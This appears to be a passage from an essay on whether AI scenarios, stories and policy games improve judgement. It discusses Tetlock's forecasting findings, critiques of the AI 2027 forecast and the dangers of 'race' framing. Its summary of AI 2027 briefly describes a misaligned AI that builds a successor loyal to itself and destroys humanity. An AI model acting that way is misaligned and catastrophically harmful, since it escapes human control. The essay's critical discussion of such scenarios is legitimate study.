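Considering several scenarios instead of one vivid story can also distort judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, tested this in work reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had experts work through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada and then give probabilities. As they imagined each possibility in more detail, they found it more likely, but they did not lower the others enough to compensate, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one.

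For example, an official might give four such outcomes chances of 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, which add up to 130%. If she bought a ticket on each outcome at those prices, she would spend $1.30. Only one ticket could win, and it would pay $1, so she would lose 30 cents whatever happened.

The experts most open to different points of view had generally made the better forecasts, but they were also the most susceptible. They were good at imagining how each story could come true. Tetlock's finding complicates the hope that scenarios will simply make people more open-minded. Readers could remove the inconsistency by checking that their probabilities add up to 100%, but the corrected numbers could still favour the best-written story.

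The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried to choose its AI scenarios systematically. Its researchers began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research and whether a binding international agreement exists. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. They discarded the combinations they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios, which they describe as "not predictive".

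This makes it harder to overlook a whole class of futures, but the selection still shapes what readers see. The researchers left out futures in which powerful models are free for anyone to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did so because policymakers have more to prepare for when misuse occurs, not because such futures seemed unlikely. That is a sensible way to choose what to prepare for, but a reader who treated the ten scenarios as a representative sample of the future would overestimate the risk of misuse.

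### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* takes the other approach and tells one story in great detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would probably come next, and more than once threw out a draft and started again. Over 100 people commented on it. Separate research papers set out the assumptions about computing power, security, the speed of progress and the goals an AI might develop.

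In the story, a fictional American company automates its own research and pulls ahead. In the autumn of 2027, its staff find evidence that their best system is misaligned, while China is only months behind. A committee must decide whether to keep using the system, and the story splits into two endings. In "Race", the committee keeps using it, the AI builds a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 it wipes out humanity. In "Slowdown", the company shuts the system down, rebuilds in a way that lets people read the AI's reasoning, and keeps its lead with computing power taken from its American rivals. The authors wrote "Race" first and added "Slowdown" to show how things might go well, though they do not recommend everything that happens in it.

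They gave two main reasons for being so specific. Writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed. And a definite prediction lets critics say exactly where they disagree, so that everyone can check later who was right. The second reason soon proved sound. A warning that AI may be very disruptive is too vague to bet on, but by the time the team answered questions on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, one reader had already used the project's form for proposing bets. He offered to bet that the American economy would not grow by more than 20% a year over any five-year period ending by 2030, and he put the record at about 13%, set during the Second World War.

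Avin (2024) names several weaknesses of fiction about AI, including the need to entertain and authors' limited accountability for their claims. *AI 2027* largely avoids the accountability problem, since its authors invited people to hold them to their dates. It is less clear that it avoids the need to entertain. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes it as "speculative science fiction" and places it among prophecies about the end of the world.

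#### The dispute over the timeline

More technical critics went after the model behind the dates. It projected how quickly AI would master longer and longer tasks, measured by the time they take a skilled person. In one version, each doubling of the length takes 10% less time than the one before. A physicist who writes as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that such a curve reaches infinity by a fixed date. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take 5.4 months, 4.9 months and so on, and the total can never exceed

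6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

On this curve, the AI can do tasks of any length after five years, however short the tasks it could do at the start. The form of the curve therefore determines most of the answer before anyone enters data about present systems. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past progress badly. The objection that the curve shapes the answer resembles the sceptics' complaint that a facilitator shapes the outcome of a game.

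Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and revised the model, but he still thought accelerating progress was plausible. People can work on a project for years, and he and his co-authors argued that moving from one-year to two-year tasks should require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. They added that their dates had never depended on the model alone. This is a fair reply, but it means readers must rely on their judgement, which the model had seemed to make unnecessary.

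The title of AI 2027 also misled some readers, because a story can have only one date and readers remember it. The authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year for the decisive advances, but Kokotajlo's own median at publication was 2028. These estimates are consistent, since a forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come later.

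Other doubts were about the physical world. On Astral Codex Ten, a reader found the story up to the end of 2027 much more believable than what follows. He noted that computing power grows by a factor of only 2.25 a year in the forecast, apparently because chips are so hard to make, while robots, weapons and medicine suddenly advance very fast from 2028. Another reader answered that the Manhattan Project increased the output of enriched uranium many thousandfold within a few years, and that thousands of tireless AI scientists might do something similar, but he doubted that people would let them do it by 2028. This was a good discussion of a hard question, and it was possible because the story lays out a specific order of events.

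#### How the predictions have done

In early 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that most of the qualitative ones were on track and that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the story. If that ratio held, the committee's decision, which comes 30 months after publication in the story, would take 30 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 46 months and come in early 2029. This is only a rough guide, because most of the acceleration in the story happens later, when AI takes over research. The grades for 2025 hardly test that part, which critics dispute most.

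A score of 65% is a good result for a detailed forecast about a fast-moving technology, and few other writers on AI have made predictions that could be scored. But the score measures the forecast's accuracy, not its effect on readers' judgement. Someone who read the story in 2025 and planned for 2027 may have planned worse than someone who never read it, while a reader who used it as a list of warning signs may have planned better.

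The evidence about readers is anecdotal. One person told the team on Astral Codex Ten that most people he knew who took the story seriously had responded with "hopeless, inert despair". The team promised recommendations for governments and companies. Another reader asked why anyone who believed the story wasn't turning to violence. One person replied that high stakes are a reason to look for actions that will work, and that violence would work badly. Both exchanges suggest that a frightening story can make people care a great deal without helping them decide what to do.

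### Whether talk of a race encourages one

Stories and games may also change the situation they describe. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as those of an actual race. Both can tempt developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. An official who often hears that her country is in a race may argue for more money and fewer rules, and officials in the other country will see the results and do the same. The paper proposes looking for ways to describe AI development that encourage cooperation.

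Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* covers a later set of essays from Cambridge University, whose contributors argue that the accuracy of the arms race framing matters less than its potential to be self-fulfilling. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which every country supports responsible AI in principle but delays concrete limits to avoid falling behind.

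A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that two earlier generations of experts wrongly believed they were in a race, rushed unnecessarily and regretted it. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, who had urged America to work on an atomic bomb, later regretted their part.

A more recent case involves ideas that AI games and scenarios share. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three beliefs became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release: that human-level AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. Some of the officials involved had come from existential risk research. Combined with rivalry with China, these beliefs led to a strategy of building human-level AI first. *AI 2027* and *Intelligence Rising* both present a fast contest between America and China,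 so a reader or player could also conclude that America should try to build it first.

Defenders reply that players also experience the dangers of a race. They see stability collapse, watch rivals attack the leader and often lose everything on a dice roll, so they should leave less keen on racing than they arrived. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* offers some support from a survey experiment. Researchers told all their American respondents that an AI arms race was beginning, then gave some of them a short article. An article urging investment to stay ahead of China made no clear difference. One that quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a catastrophic war reduced agreement with more military spending on AI by 27%.

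But a third article gave the same warning of war with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone, and it had no clear effect. A result that depends on which famous person is quoted is weak evidence. Every respondent also heard that a race had begun, so the experiment could not show the effect of the word "race". Testing that would require a group who read about the same American and Chinese investments without the word.

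The example with two developers helps explain why both sides could be right. When a disaster loses a player 200 points, the player should wait only if the chance that the rival hurries is below 47%. Suppose an official starts out thinking that chance is 40%, so she favours waiting. A game might teach her that disasters are worse than she thought, which raises the 47% limit, and that rivals nearly always hurry, which raises her 40% estimate. If her estimate rises to 60% and her view of disaster stays the same, she will now favour hurrying. If she also comes to think a disaster would lose her 250 points, the limit rises to 79% and she will still wait. A game that shows the harm done by hurrying can therefore make players more or less likely to hurry, depending on which lesson they take more seriously. A facilitator could find out which it was by asking players, before and after the game, how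 bad a disaster would be and what they expect the other side to do.

### A study that would settle more

A better study would assign people at random to play a game, read a story or attend a briefing. All three groups should spend the same number of hours on the same facts and have the same chance to discuss them. Otherwise, the players might do better just because they talked to each other. Participants should include officials and company staff, since the organisers most want to improve their judgement.

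The researchers would measure each of the four effects separately and come back six months later.

| Effect | How to measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing more | Questions with agreed answers, such as what a thief can do with a model's weights | Same day and after six months |
| Caring more | Ratings of concern, with similar questions about other risks for comparison | Same day and after six months |
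| Judging likelihood better | Forecasts of about 30 events that will be settled within six months, plus a check that exclusive outcomes add up to 100% | Forecasts on the same day, scores after six months |
| Acting differently | A memo on an unfamiliar AI incident, graded by people who don't know the writer's group, and a record of what participants have done at work | After six months |

The researchers also need to know that their questions could detect a change. In its main experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared reading packets that described AI in more or less human terms. As a precaution, one extra group read a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks to society. If even that packet didn't measurably change readers' answers, finding no difference between the other groups would be weak evidence that the wording had no effect.

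Such a study is feasible but needs many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, the size of the effect on closeness in *The As-If Machine*, researchers need about 115 independent people per group. Players in the same session influence each other, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent people. If a tenth of the variation in scores comes from which session people attended, the number needed rises to about 220. Allowing for a quarter to drop out within six months, each group needs about 290 people, or 29 sessions of ten. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* ran more games than that. But better forecasting is probably harder to produce than a feeling of closeness, and detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take almost a hundred sessions per group.

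Researchers could run a much cheaper experiment with *AI 2027* by giving half the readers the "Race" ending and half the "Slowdown" ending, then asking everyone how likely a catastrophe is. Both groups would read the same story up to the committee's decision, and its authors consider both endings possible. If the "Race" readers gave much higher estimates, the ending they happened to read would have changed their view of the real world. A third group could read both endings and give a probability for each, and one for all other outcomes. Researchers could then see whether the second ending balances the first or whether the probabilities add up to more than 100%, as the results from Tetlock's experts suggest they would.
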